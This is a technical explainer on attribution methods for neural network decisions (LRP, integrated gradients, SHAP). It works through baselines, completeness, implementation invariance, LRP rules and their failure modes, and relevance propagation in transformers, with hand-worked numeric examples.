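# Attribution methods for neural network decisions: layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients and SHAP, their costs and their local view

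## What an attribution score is and what it is measured against

Attribution methods explain single decisions of a trained neural network. They take one input, such as a photograph, and one output, such as the network's score for "cat", and divide the credit for that output among the parts of the input, called *features*. Features can be, for example, pixels, word pieces (tokens) or columns of a table. The result, an *attribution*, is a list of numbers, one per feature. The number is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Some methods also give credit to neurons inside the network.

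The three best-known methods date from 2015 to 2017. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. The aim was to let human experts check an image classifier's decision pixel by pixel. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed integrated gradients (IG), which adds up the network's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing joint winnings.

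People use the scores mostly to check models and find their faults. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied IG to a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs, and the credit was concentrated on a few pixels that looked like lesions. IG also showed that a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for wrongly treated the word "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question. In pathology, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used LRP to colour tissue images red where pixels favoured a class and blue where they counted against it. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) mentions lending, where an attribution gives each feature's influence on the decision about one applicant.

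### The network as a function

Attribution methods treat a network as a function f that turns many input numbers into one output number. Real networks have many outputs, so the user first picks one, such as the score of a class or the logit of a token (the raw score that a language model gives a candidate next token before it converts scores into probabilities). Attributions for "cat" and "dog" are therefore computed separately, even for the same photograph.

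A neural network has layers between its input and output. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, often adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a small network might have one hidden neuron, h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), and the output f = 3h. For the input (2, 1), the weighted sum is 2·2 − 1 = 3, the ReLU leaves it at 3, and the output is 3·3 = 9. Running the network from input to output like this is called a *forward pass*.

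The *gradient* lists the slope of the output f with respect to each feature. Each slope is how fast f changes when that feature moves a little and the others stay fixed. A *backward pass* computes all the slopes together by starting at the output and multiplying slopes back to the features. Here f rises by 3 for each unit of h, the ReLU has slope 1 because its input is positive, and h rises by 2 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 1 for each unit of x₂. The gradient at (2, 1) is therefore (6, −3). At (1, 3) the weighted sum is −1, so the ReLU outputs zero and the gradient is (0, 0).

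### Where everyone agrees

Without ReLUs, the model is just f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … Feature i then contributes its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ, and the constant b belongs to no feature. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* used LRP to study how individual people walk. It gives this transparency as a main reason scientists like linear models, and describes LRP as a way to extend it to nonlinear ones.

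Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. For someone who puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first and $10,000 from the second. Ranking the investments by their slopes, 1.05 and 10, would reverse that order. The slopes are the right basis for deciding where to put the next dollar, but they don't account for how much is invested in each.

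Two simple methods give this same answer. *Gradient-times-input* multiplies each feature's slope by its value. The *leave-one-out score* is the change in the output when one feature is removed and all the others are kept. If removing a feature means setting it to zero, removing the first investment lowers the output by $105,000 whatever the second one is. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, connect this reasoning with Mill's method of difference, which finds a cause by comparing two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

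### Where the agreement ends

The function f = x₁·x₂ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). Removing either feature brings the output to 0, so each has a leave-one-out score of 1, and the scores add up to 2, twice the output. Gradient-times-input also gives a total of 2, because the slope for each feature is the value of the other, which is 1, and multiplying it by the feature's own value of 1 gives a score of 1.

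The problem is *interaction*, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Interaction depends only on how the model combines the features. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) points out that it has nothing to do with whether they are correlated in the data. Interaction can also occur without multiplying features together. For example, the one-neuron network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives the same outputs as the product x₁x₂ whenever both inputs are 0 or 1.

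Leave-one-out scores can also add up to too little. Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021) face the same problem when they divide an investment fund's results among its strategies. In *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, they consider two features, either of which is enough on its own. Removing one changes nothing because the other is still enough, so both leave-one-out scores are zero, although the two features together account for the whole result. If we instead start from nothing and add each feature alone, the scores add up to too much here and too little in the previous case. The table shows the scores for three small functions, with (0, 0) as the starting point.

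| Function, at input (1, 1) | Output change to explain | Leave-one-out | Gradient-times-input | Each feature added alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + 3x₂ | 5 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| x₁·x₂ (both needed) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) (either suffices) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

One could also add the features one at a time and record how much each changes the output. These changes sum to the right total, but for x₁·x₂ the feature added second gets all the credit, so reversing the order reverses the attribution. The crux, according to Moehle and colleagues, is that what a feature adds depends on which features are already present, yet an attribution has to replace all those different gains with one number.

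For the product, no pair of numbers can do this without loss. To predict every on/off combination by addition, the scores a₁ and a₂ would each have to be 0, because either input alone yields nothing, but they would also have to sum to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version for gradient-times-input, IG, a common form of LRP, leave-one-out and a related method, DeepLIFT. Scores from these methods correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case all the methods coincide. So no set of scores is uniquely right for a nonlinear network, and the designer of a method has to choose which facts about the network its scores will preserve.

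### Two properties a method can promise

The *baseline* is the reference input, or set of reference inputs, that stands for a feature being absent. In the examples so far it was all zeros. One desirable property of attribution scores is *completeness*, which means that they add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output at the real input x minus the output at the baseline x′. In the product example, the scores (½, ½) are complete, and an even split looks fair because the two features play identical roles. LRP's version of completeness, *conservation*, keeps the total the same from layer to layer.

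Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately bad rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For 3x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), the output is 2, and the rule assigns 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂. These scores sum to the output, but x₂ gets a positive score even though it lowered the output.

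Adding a few requirements makes the property much stronger, perhaps too strong. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) also require that a feature with no effect anywhere scores zero, and that the scores for a sum of models equal the sums of the models' scores. For a linear model, the only score that meets all these requirements is the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline. For a smooth nonlinear model, any method that meets them equals a form of gradient-times-input plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the possible size of that remainder shrinks as the model gets closer to linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau take this as a reason to distrust the requirements, since gradient-times-input has known faults, such as often tracing the edges in a picture whatever the network has learned.

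The other promise is *implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues offer this pair:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks always give the same output, because their inner sums agree when x₁ is at least 1 and both output zero when it is smaller. At (3, 1) each outputs 1. LRP divides that 1 differently in the two networks, while IG gives the same attributions for both because it uses only the slopes of the overall function. The argument for requiring the same attributions is that training may settle on either version for accidental reasons, such as the random starting weights, and an explanation should not depend on such accidents. This is persuasive if the aim is to explain the function, but someone who wants to know how a particular network arrives at its output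 might reasonably accept different attributions for different internal computations.

### Compared with what?

Completeness needs the baseline that is already in its formula. If a model outputs 5 for every input, no feature has any effect, so every score should be zero. But without the baseline's output to subtract, the scores would have to add up to 5.

The choice of comparison matters even in the linear case, where the agreement above depended on an unstated comparison with zero. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.1 points for every thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. The applicant's income adds 4 points compared with no income, but subtracts 1 point compared with an average applicant's income of $50,000. The sign changes even though the model and the applicant stay the same. SHAP compares against an average. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent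 features, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) repeat the exercise with the product x₁·x₂. Against the baseline (0, 0), IG and the Shapley value (the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP) both split the credit evenly. Against (1, 0), x₁ is already at 1 and only x₂ has changed, so IG gives all the credit to x₂, and both answers are correct for their baselines.

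The question "Which feature mattered?" is incomplete without a reference for comparison. For SHAP, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the full question as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the model's average output, and notes that there may be no actual input that produces this average. *The Explanation Game* (2019) recommends that the person who wants the explanation choose the reference deliberately instead of leaving it as a software setting.

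Researchers disagree about how hard it is to choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that most networks have a natural one, such as a black image for object recognition. Bach and colleagues described relevance relative to the point of greatest uncertainty, where the classifier's output favours neither class. Later studies suggest caution about calling any baseline natural. In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) review studies that tried black images, noise, blurred pictures and averages and found that the attributions could differ greatly. They also report a conceptual problem that Ancona and colleagues raised. A baseline has to consist of ordinary input values, so a black pixel may mean either that nothing is there or that something black is. If the baseline is black and the object is a black cat, the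 cat's pixels match the baseline, and IG and gradient-times-input give them no credit.

### Two meanings of "global"

The word "global" has two uses in this literature, and they can conflict. Ancona and colleagues call an attribution *local* if it describes the response to infinitesimal changes around the input, and *global* if it describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline, which may be far from the input. In the investment example, the slopes 1.05 and 10 are local in this sense and the dollar amounts are global. Morasso and colleagues still followed this usage in 2025, while *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) labelled LRP and similar methods "semi-local".

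Covert and colleagues give the more common definition, by which a local explanation covers one prediction and a global one covers the model's behaviour across the whole dataset. This definition reverses the labels in the investment example. The slopes are global because they hold for every investor, while the dollar amounts are local because they belong to one investor's case. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, separates the question of how far a method moves the input from that of how much of the model it explains.

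From here on, a "local" explanation covers one decision on one input, and a "global" explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. LRP, IG and SHAP all produce local explanations, even when the baseline is far from the input.

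## Layer-wise relevance propagation: passing the output back through the network

Bach and colleagues start LRP at the output neuron and set its *relevance* to the whole output f(x). Relevance is LRP's name for the credit held by a neuron or an input. LRP then passes each neuron's relevance back to the neurons that feed it, layer by layer, until it reaches the input features.

Each transfer of relevance along a connection is called a *message*. The messages a neuron sends must add up to its relevance, and so must the messages it receives. If every neuron meets both conditions, the relevances in every layer add up to the same total, f(x), a property known as LRP's conservation law.

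The conditions don't fix the size of each message. The most direct choice, which this section calls the basic rule, makes it proportional to what the lower neuron contributed in the forward pass:

message from j to i = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the *activation* of the lower neuron i (the number it produced in the forward pass), wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j, zⱼ is the sum of j's weighted inputs, and Rⱼ is j's relevance. A neuron that supplied a third of the sum gets a third of j's relevance, and one whose contribution has the opposite sign to the sum gets a negative share.

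### A network worked by hand

Take two features, x = (1, 2), and two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = 1
- y = h₁ + h₂ = 4

The output has relevance 4. It received 3 from h₁ and 1 from h₂, so it passes 3 back to h₁ and 1 back to h₂. The contributions to h₁ were 1 and 2, and those to h₂ were −1 and 2.

| Basic rule | To x₁ | To x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| From h₁ (relevance 3) | 1 | 2 |
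| From h₂ (relevance 1) | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 0 | 4 |

The network uses x₁ even though x₁ has a score of zero. It raised h₁ by 1 and lowered h₂ by 1, and the two effects cancel.

A neuron's *bias*, the constant it adds, is part of the sum zⱼ, so it receives a share of the relevance that never reaches the features. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), the output is 1 and the contributions are 1, 1 and −1. The basic rule assigns 1 to each feature and −1 to the bias, so the features' relevance totals 2, although the output is 1. Bach and colleagues let the user spread the bias's share over the inputs. Spreading it equally here gives each feature ½.

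### When the basic rule equals gradient-times-input

In the small network, y has slope 0 with respect to x₁ and slope 2 with respect to x₂. Gradient-times-input therefore also gives (0, 4), and there is a mathematical reason for the match.

Suppose a neuron's relevance equals its activation times the slope of the output with respect to that activation. This is true of the output neuron, where the slope is 1. The message from neuron j to neuron i is then aᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ, times aⱼ, times the slope at j. If the ReLU at j is on, aⱼ and zⱼ are equal and cancel, leaving aᵢ times the term that an ordinary backward pass would compute for that connection. If the ReLU is off, j's relevance is zero and nothing passes. The messages to neuron i therefore add up to its activation times its slope, so the same relation holds at every layer down to the input features.

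According to *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), the cancellation requires a network with only linear layers (including convolutions), ReLUs and max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values. Other nonlinearities break the cancellation. For example, the single neuron tanh(x) outputs 0.76 at x = 1, and the basic rule assigns all of it to the feature. Gradient-times-input assigns only 0.42, because that is the slope at x = 1.

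For ReLU networks, then, LRP's basic rule adds nothing to an existing method, so anything distinctive about LRP must come from its other rules.

### One definition, many rules

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints and point out that different algorithms can satisfy them and give different results. They also suggest an optional ordering constraint, under which an input that contributes more should not receive a smaller share of the relevance.

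The constraints can also be applied to classifiers that aren't neural networks. One of the paper's experiments used an older kind of image classifier, trained to detect whether a small image tile contained a polygon. The resulting map was positive near polygons, negative near circles and close to zero elsewhere, although the training labels didn't include the positions of the shapes.

People mostly use four rules for neural networks. For each rule, the table gives the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i, and the scores for the small network when both layers use that rule. A superscript plus or minus sign keeps only the positive or negative part of a number.

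| Rule | Share that goes to i | Scores at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σaw | (0, 4) |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | aᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σaw + ε) | (0.2, 2) |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σa(w + γw⁺) | (2/3, 10/3) |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 1 and β = 0 | α(aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σ(aw)⁺ − β(aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σ(aw)⁻ | (1, 3) |

The epsilon rule deals with division by small numbers. If a neuron's contributions are 10 and −9.9, they sum to 0.1, and the basic rule turns a relevance of 1 into messages of 100 and −99. Adding a small ε to the denominator (or subtracting it, if the sum is negative) keeps the messages bounded. However, ε also absorbs some relevance. With the deliberately large ε of 1 in the table, only 2.2 of the original 4 reaches the features.

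The alpha-beta rule avoids small denominators by normalising positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of later papers, α − β = 1, and raising both gives more weight to evidence against the output. With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, h₂ passes −1 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. But h₁ has no negative contributions for the β term, so the formula doubles its relevance from 3 to 6 unless the software handles this case separately. With α = 1 and β = 0, often called the *z⁺ rule*, negative contributions receive no relevance.

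The gamma rule, from 2019, favours positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. With γ = 1 it doubles every positive weight. For h₁ both weights double, so the shares stay at 1 and 2. For h₂ the contributions become −1 and 4, which sum to 3, so x₁ gets −1/3 and x₂ gets 4/3. The totals are 2/3 for x₁ and 10/3 for x₂. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) explains that the rule treats positive and negative contributions alike when γ is zero and approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows.

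Practitioners usually mix the rules, commonly using the basic rule near the output, epsilon in the middle, gamma in the lower layers and a special rule for the pixels. Neurons near the output often respond to a mixture of classes, so it helps to keep all the evidence against a class. Lower down, the many stacked layers make the gradient erratic. Epsilon helps by filtering out weak contributions, and gamma by spreading relevance over whole parts of an object instead of scattered pixels. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that γ = 0 typically gives noisy maps, while a larger γ, especially in lower layers, gives steadier maps that are closer to Shapley values.

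In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) find these reasons vague. They quote the advice accompanying the recipe to inspect the network's layers and ask the human what kind of explanation is easiest to understand. In their view, this leaves the user free to pick any rule.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

LRP's developers did offer a theory to justify the rules. It uses the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a straight line near a chosen point x̃:

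f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + (slope at x̃) · (x − x̃)

If x̃ is a *root point*, meaning that f is zero there, the output is approximately a sum of one term per feature, each a slope times a distance, and these terms can serve as attributions. Bach and colleagues considered applying this to the whole network, but good root points are hard to find. The nearest one may look the same as the original image to a person, and a search along the line towards an image of another class is likely to end at an unnatural picture.

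*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) instead applies the Taylor expansion to one neuron at a time. For example, the neuron h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) equals 1 at (1, 2) and reaches zero along the line x₁ = x₂. Any point on that line can serve as the root point, and each divides the relevance differently between x₁ and x₂.

| Root point for h₂ | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Resulting rule |
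|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | 2 | Basic |
| (2/3, 2/3) | −1/3 | 4/3 | Gamma, γ = 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | z⁺ |
| (1.5, 1.5) | ½ | ½ | Proportional to squared weights |

Each of the four splits adds up to 1. The 2015 paper proves that three rules derived this way, including z⁺ and the squared-weight rule, give non-negative scores that sum to the output, provided the biases are zero or negative.

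Extending this from one neuron to a deep network also requires assuming that each neuron's relevance behaves like its activation times a positive constant, so that it can be treated as another ReLU neuron when relevance is passed to the layer below. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) argues that if this holds in one layer, it holds approximately in the layer below. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same reasoning to present the z⁺ rule as a Taylor decomposition repeated from the top layer to the bottom.

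In an early objection, *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) proved that including the higher-order terms of the expansion leads to the same rules, and judged the theory an inappropriate foundation for LRP. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, and the straight-line formula is exact only if the root point lies in the same piece as the input. Sixt and Landgraf went further by proving that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region of permitted root points. They also tested four rules on 1,000 random inputs to a small three-layer network, and every rule placed some root points outside the permitted piece. Some root points produced the same output as the original input, so they could not explain that output.

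They also show that if the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to a form of gradient-times-input. If the root points move with the input, the explanation also depends on how they move. The theory puts almost no limit on this movement, so one can choose root points to justify any explanation.

 

### Does the wiring matter?

In ReLU networks, the basic rule equals gradient-times-input as long as the relevance assigned to the biases is not redistributed. Gradients depend only on the function the network computes, so under this condition the rule satisfies implementation invariance.

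The example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how the treatment of biases can break it. Their two networks subtract the constant 1 at different points. At (3, 1), the basic rule gives the features scores of (3, −1) in both networks if it assigns the constant a share of the output. If it leaves the constant out of the sum and divides the whole output of 1 between the features, the scores are (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other.

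Other rules break invariance even when the network has no biases. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) or as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both output 1 at (1, 3).

| Rule | x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| z⁺ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

In the first wiring the ReLU is off, so x₁ is the only contributor. In the second, x₂ sends 3 straight to the output and the ReLU subtracts 2. The gamma rule doubles the positive weight, which makes the contributions 6 and −2, with a sum of 4. The direct connection from x₂ gets 1.5 and the ReLU gets −0.5. Inside the ReLU, the contributions are 6 from x₂ and −1 from x₁, so its −0.5 splits into −0.6 for x₂ and 0.1 for x₁. Under the z⁺ rule, all the credit moves from x₁ in the first wiring to x₂ in the second.

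Someone could exploit this on purpose by adding a third feature, x₃ = 1, to the small network and feeding it into two neurons that each output 96, one added to y and the other subtracted. The output is still 4 and x₃ can never affect it, but the z⁺ rule counts only the positive contributions of 3, 1 and 96, so it gives x₃ 3.84 of the 4. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) does much the same to VGG19, a standard image classifier. The modified network computes the same function, but the z⁺ rule moves nearly all the credit to image regions with no influence on the output. Products cause a similar problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) shows that the scores for x₁x₂x₃ depend on which pair the network multiplies first.

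Defenders of LRP accept that it can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function, but dispute that an attribution method must avoid this. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* calls invariance desirable from a functional point of view, but notes that LRP explains a prediction as messages passing through a network, so the result depends on the network's structure by design. On this view, the two wirings of min(x₁, x₂) compute their answer differently. When x₁ is smaller, one starts from x₁ and subtracts nothing, while the other starts from x₂ and subtracts the difference.

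That reply doesn't justify giving x₃ nearly all the credit in the example above, where x₃ has no effect on the output. Defenders also accept that some differences in wiring are accidental. The same paper recommends *canonization*, which rewrites a network into a standard form before LRP runs, for instance by merging a normalisation layer with the convolution next to it. This removes some accidental differences, but the user has to decide which ones are accidental.

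### Maps that hardly depend on the later layers

A more damaging finding concerns the z⁺ rule and its relatives. Sixt and colleagues used the z⁺ rule on the image classifier VGG-16 to compute two maps for one photograph, one explaining the score for "Persian cat" and the other the score for "King Charles spaniel". After scaling, the maps were almost identical.

Repeated averaging causes this. Under the z⁺ rule every share is zero or positive, so each layer mixes the relevance it receives. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance straight down and 40% across. If all the relevance starts on the left, the split is 60/40 after one layer, 52/48 after two and 50.4/49.6 after three. If it all starts on the right, the split after three layers is 49.6/50.4, which is nearly the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative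 matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change only the overall size of the map, and scaling the map for display removes that difference.

Negative shares can prevent this. If the neurons pass 160% straight down and −60% across, the shares still sum to 100%, but the difference between left and right grows by a factor of 2.2 per layer instead of shrinking to a fifth. This may also explain why rules that keep negative contributions in full tend to give noisier maps. In *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) similarly analyse LRP's numerical behaviour as a product of modified gradient matrices.

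To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues put two random sets of relevance into a layer and checked how similar they were when they reached the input. They used 200 ImageNet photographs and two large networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The basic rule and the related method DeepLIFT kept the two sets apart. The other backward methods with modified rules mostly brought them to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The sets also converged under the common setting α = 2, β = 1, despite its negative shares.

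Combining different rules helps in part. With the basic rule in the last layers and alpha-beta in the convolutions, the VGG-16 maps did respond to changes in the later layers, but mostly through a coarse brightening or dimming of regions, with the fine detail unchanged. On ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* had earlier reported that LRP maps barely distinguish classes, and proposed subtracting the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen one. Sixt and colleagues reply that subtraction does not remove the convergence.

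LRP's supporters have answered with evidence that the maps work. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested methods on questions about computer-generated scenes, where the objects relevant to each question are known. LRP was among the most accurate methods, and the paper suggested that the convergence might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf then trained the same kind of network and compared 1,000 z⁺ maps. The map changed when they asked a different question, but not when they explained a different answer to the same question. They trace this to the network's design, in which the image and question layers are trained together, so that activations already match the question before the final layers act. The map can therefore highlight the right object while containing almost no information about the answer.

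In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, including several of LRP's inventors, instead question tests that randomise a network's later weights and score a method by how much its map changes. Pure noise scores very well on such tests. A network with random later layers also keeps much of its earlier structure, so if the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can make it relevant. When the group covered image regions with blurred copies, several LRP variants predicted the change in output better than IG did. These are good reasons not to rank methods by randomisation alone, but they don't explain why the cat and the spaniel have nearly the same map in an intact network.

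*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes instead that such maps show the input information the network used and do not score the inputs. This would explain their clear outlines, but it means abandoning the claim that they divide credit for one particular output.

### Backward attribution as a game

The z⁺ rule can be interpreted as a random walk from the output to the features. In the small network, the walk goes from y to h₁ with probability 3/4 and to h₂ with probability 1/4. From h₁ it goes to x₁ with probability 1/3 and to x₂ with probability 2/3, and from h₂ it always goes to x₂. It therefore ends at x₁ with probability 1/4 and at x₂ with probability 3/4. Multiplying these probabilities by the output, 4, gives the z⁺ scores (1, 3).

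A single walker can't represent evidence against the output, so Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Playing the network backward*, add an opponent. The turn passes to the other player whenever the path crosses a negative weight. A feature's score is the weighted frequency of paths that reach it on the first player's turn minus the frequency on the opponent's. The players choose their routes to maximise a payoff plus a bonus for randomness. When the bonus has its standard strength, the best strategies select inputs in proportion to how much each contributes, and the scores are exactly those of the alpha-beta rule. The epsilon term becomes an option to stop early. In a simpler version where players decide only whether to stop or continue, the scores equal the gradient.

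The game justifies every choice of α and β in the alpha-beta family, whereas deep Taylor decomposition had justified only the z⁺ rule. But the game justifies them all equally well, so it doesn't help a user choose between them. Its practical use so far is in designing and comparing rules. One variant, tested on a vision transformer, located objects better than every method it was compared with. The attention layers in this type of network need their own rules.

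The game also lets researchers compare the paths before adding them up into a map. *Playing the Network Backward* reports that when a trained network's weights are gradually randomised, the distribution of paths changes clearly even where the maps still look alike. This suggests that the backward calculation retains information about the later layers that is lost when all the paths ending at the same pixel are combined into one score.

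## Relevance propagation in transformers

Bach and colleagues designed LRP for neurons that compute a weighted sum of their inputs, with weights fixed in training. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, so LRP needs extra rules for these multiplications.

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and mixes information between tokens through *attention*. For each token, it computes three more lists, called the query, the key and the value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score, Z. A *softmax* turns the scores into positive weights, A, that sum to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output, O = AV, is the average of the values, V, weighted by A.

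Suppose a token attends to two others with scores of 1.1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of about ¾ and ¼. If their values are the single numbers 4 and 8, the output is ¾·4 + ¼·8 = 5. The two tokens contribute 3 and 2 if the weights are treated as fixed. But the weights also depend on the input, so part of the credit arguably belongs to whatever produced them. The softmax is also hard to attribute because it outputs ½ and ½ even when both scores are zero, so some of its output doesn't come from its inputs.

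*Layer normalisation* keeps numbers in a steady range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1). Since scaling the input doesn't change the output, gradient-times-input scores add up to almost zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that the fraction of relevance left after this step is ε/(ε + variance), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

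### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues treat two quantities as constants while they explain a decision: the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation. Both steps then become ordinary weighted sums, and LRP's basic rule applies. For attention, the rule is:

message from O to Vᵢ = (AᵢVᵢ / O) · R

Here R is the relevance of the output. In the example, a relevance of 5 divides into 3 for the first value and 2 for the second. The scores, queries and keys receive no relevance. Later papers call this method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation".

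It is easy to program, since the user only marks the two quantities as constants and runs gradient-times-input. The basic rule therefore amounts to gradient-times-input, as it does in ReLU networks, except that here some parts of the network are held constant.

Ali and colleagues tested it on nine datasets of text, images and molecules. For text, they replaced every token with a placeholder, restored the real tokens from most to least relevant, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, the area under this curve was 0.847 for gradient-times-input and 0.908 for CP-LRP. Freezing only the attention weights gave 0.855, while freezing only the layer normalisation gave 0.907. Nearly all the improvement on this dataset therefore came from freezing the normalisation, so the result is weak evidence for ignoring how the attention weights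 arise.

### Splitting the credit between weights and values

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, do send relevance through the attention weights. Their method, AttnLRP, gives half of each product's relevance to each factor. If token j attends to token i, and p numbers the entries in a value list, the rules are:

relevance of Aⱼᵢ = Σₚ (AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / 2Oⱼₚ) · Rⱼₚ

relevance of Vᵢₚ = Σⱼ (AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / 2Oⱼₚ) · Rⱼₚ

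The even split matches the Shapley value for a product of two numbers measured from zero.

The relevance of the weights then has to pass back through the softmax. AttnLRP replaces the softmax with a straight-line approximation at the actual scores, which gives:

relevance of Zᵢ = Zᵢ · (relevance of Aᵢ − Aᵢ · total relevance of A)

Finally, each score's relevance splits evenly between the query and the key. The table applies both methods to the example.

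| Method | Value 4 | Value 8 | Score 1.1 | Score 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | −0.41 | 0 | 2.09 |

The score of 1.1 gets negative relevance because raising it would shift weight towards the smaller value and lower the output. CP-LRP leaves out this information. However, 2.91 of the original relevance of 5 is missing. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to a hidden bias because, they argue, a softmax produces output even when all its inputs are zero. They report that most earlier attempts to enforce strict conservation at this step could become numerically unstable.

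The softmax rule also depends on where zero lies on the scale of scores. Adding 1 to both scores doesn't change the weights or the output, but it changes the scores' relevance from −0.41 and 0 to −0.79 and 0.38.

### The order of multiplication

The even split also makes relevance depend on the order in which a network multiplies three or more numbers. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* gives the example of y = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the last step multiplies 6 by 4. Each of those factors gets 12, and the 12 for x₁x₂ is then split evenly, so x₁ and x₂ get 6 each. If the network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets 12.

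| Scores | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Even split, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

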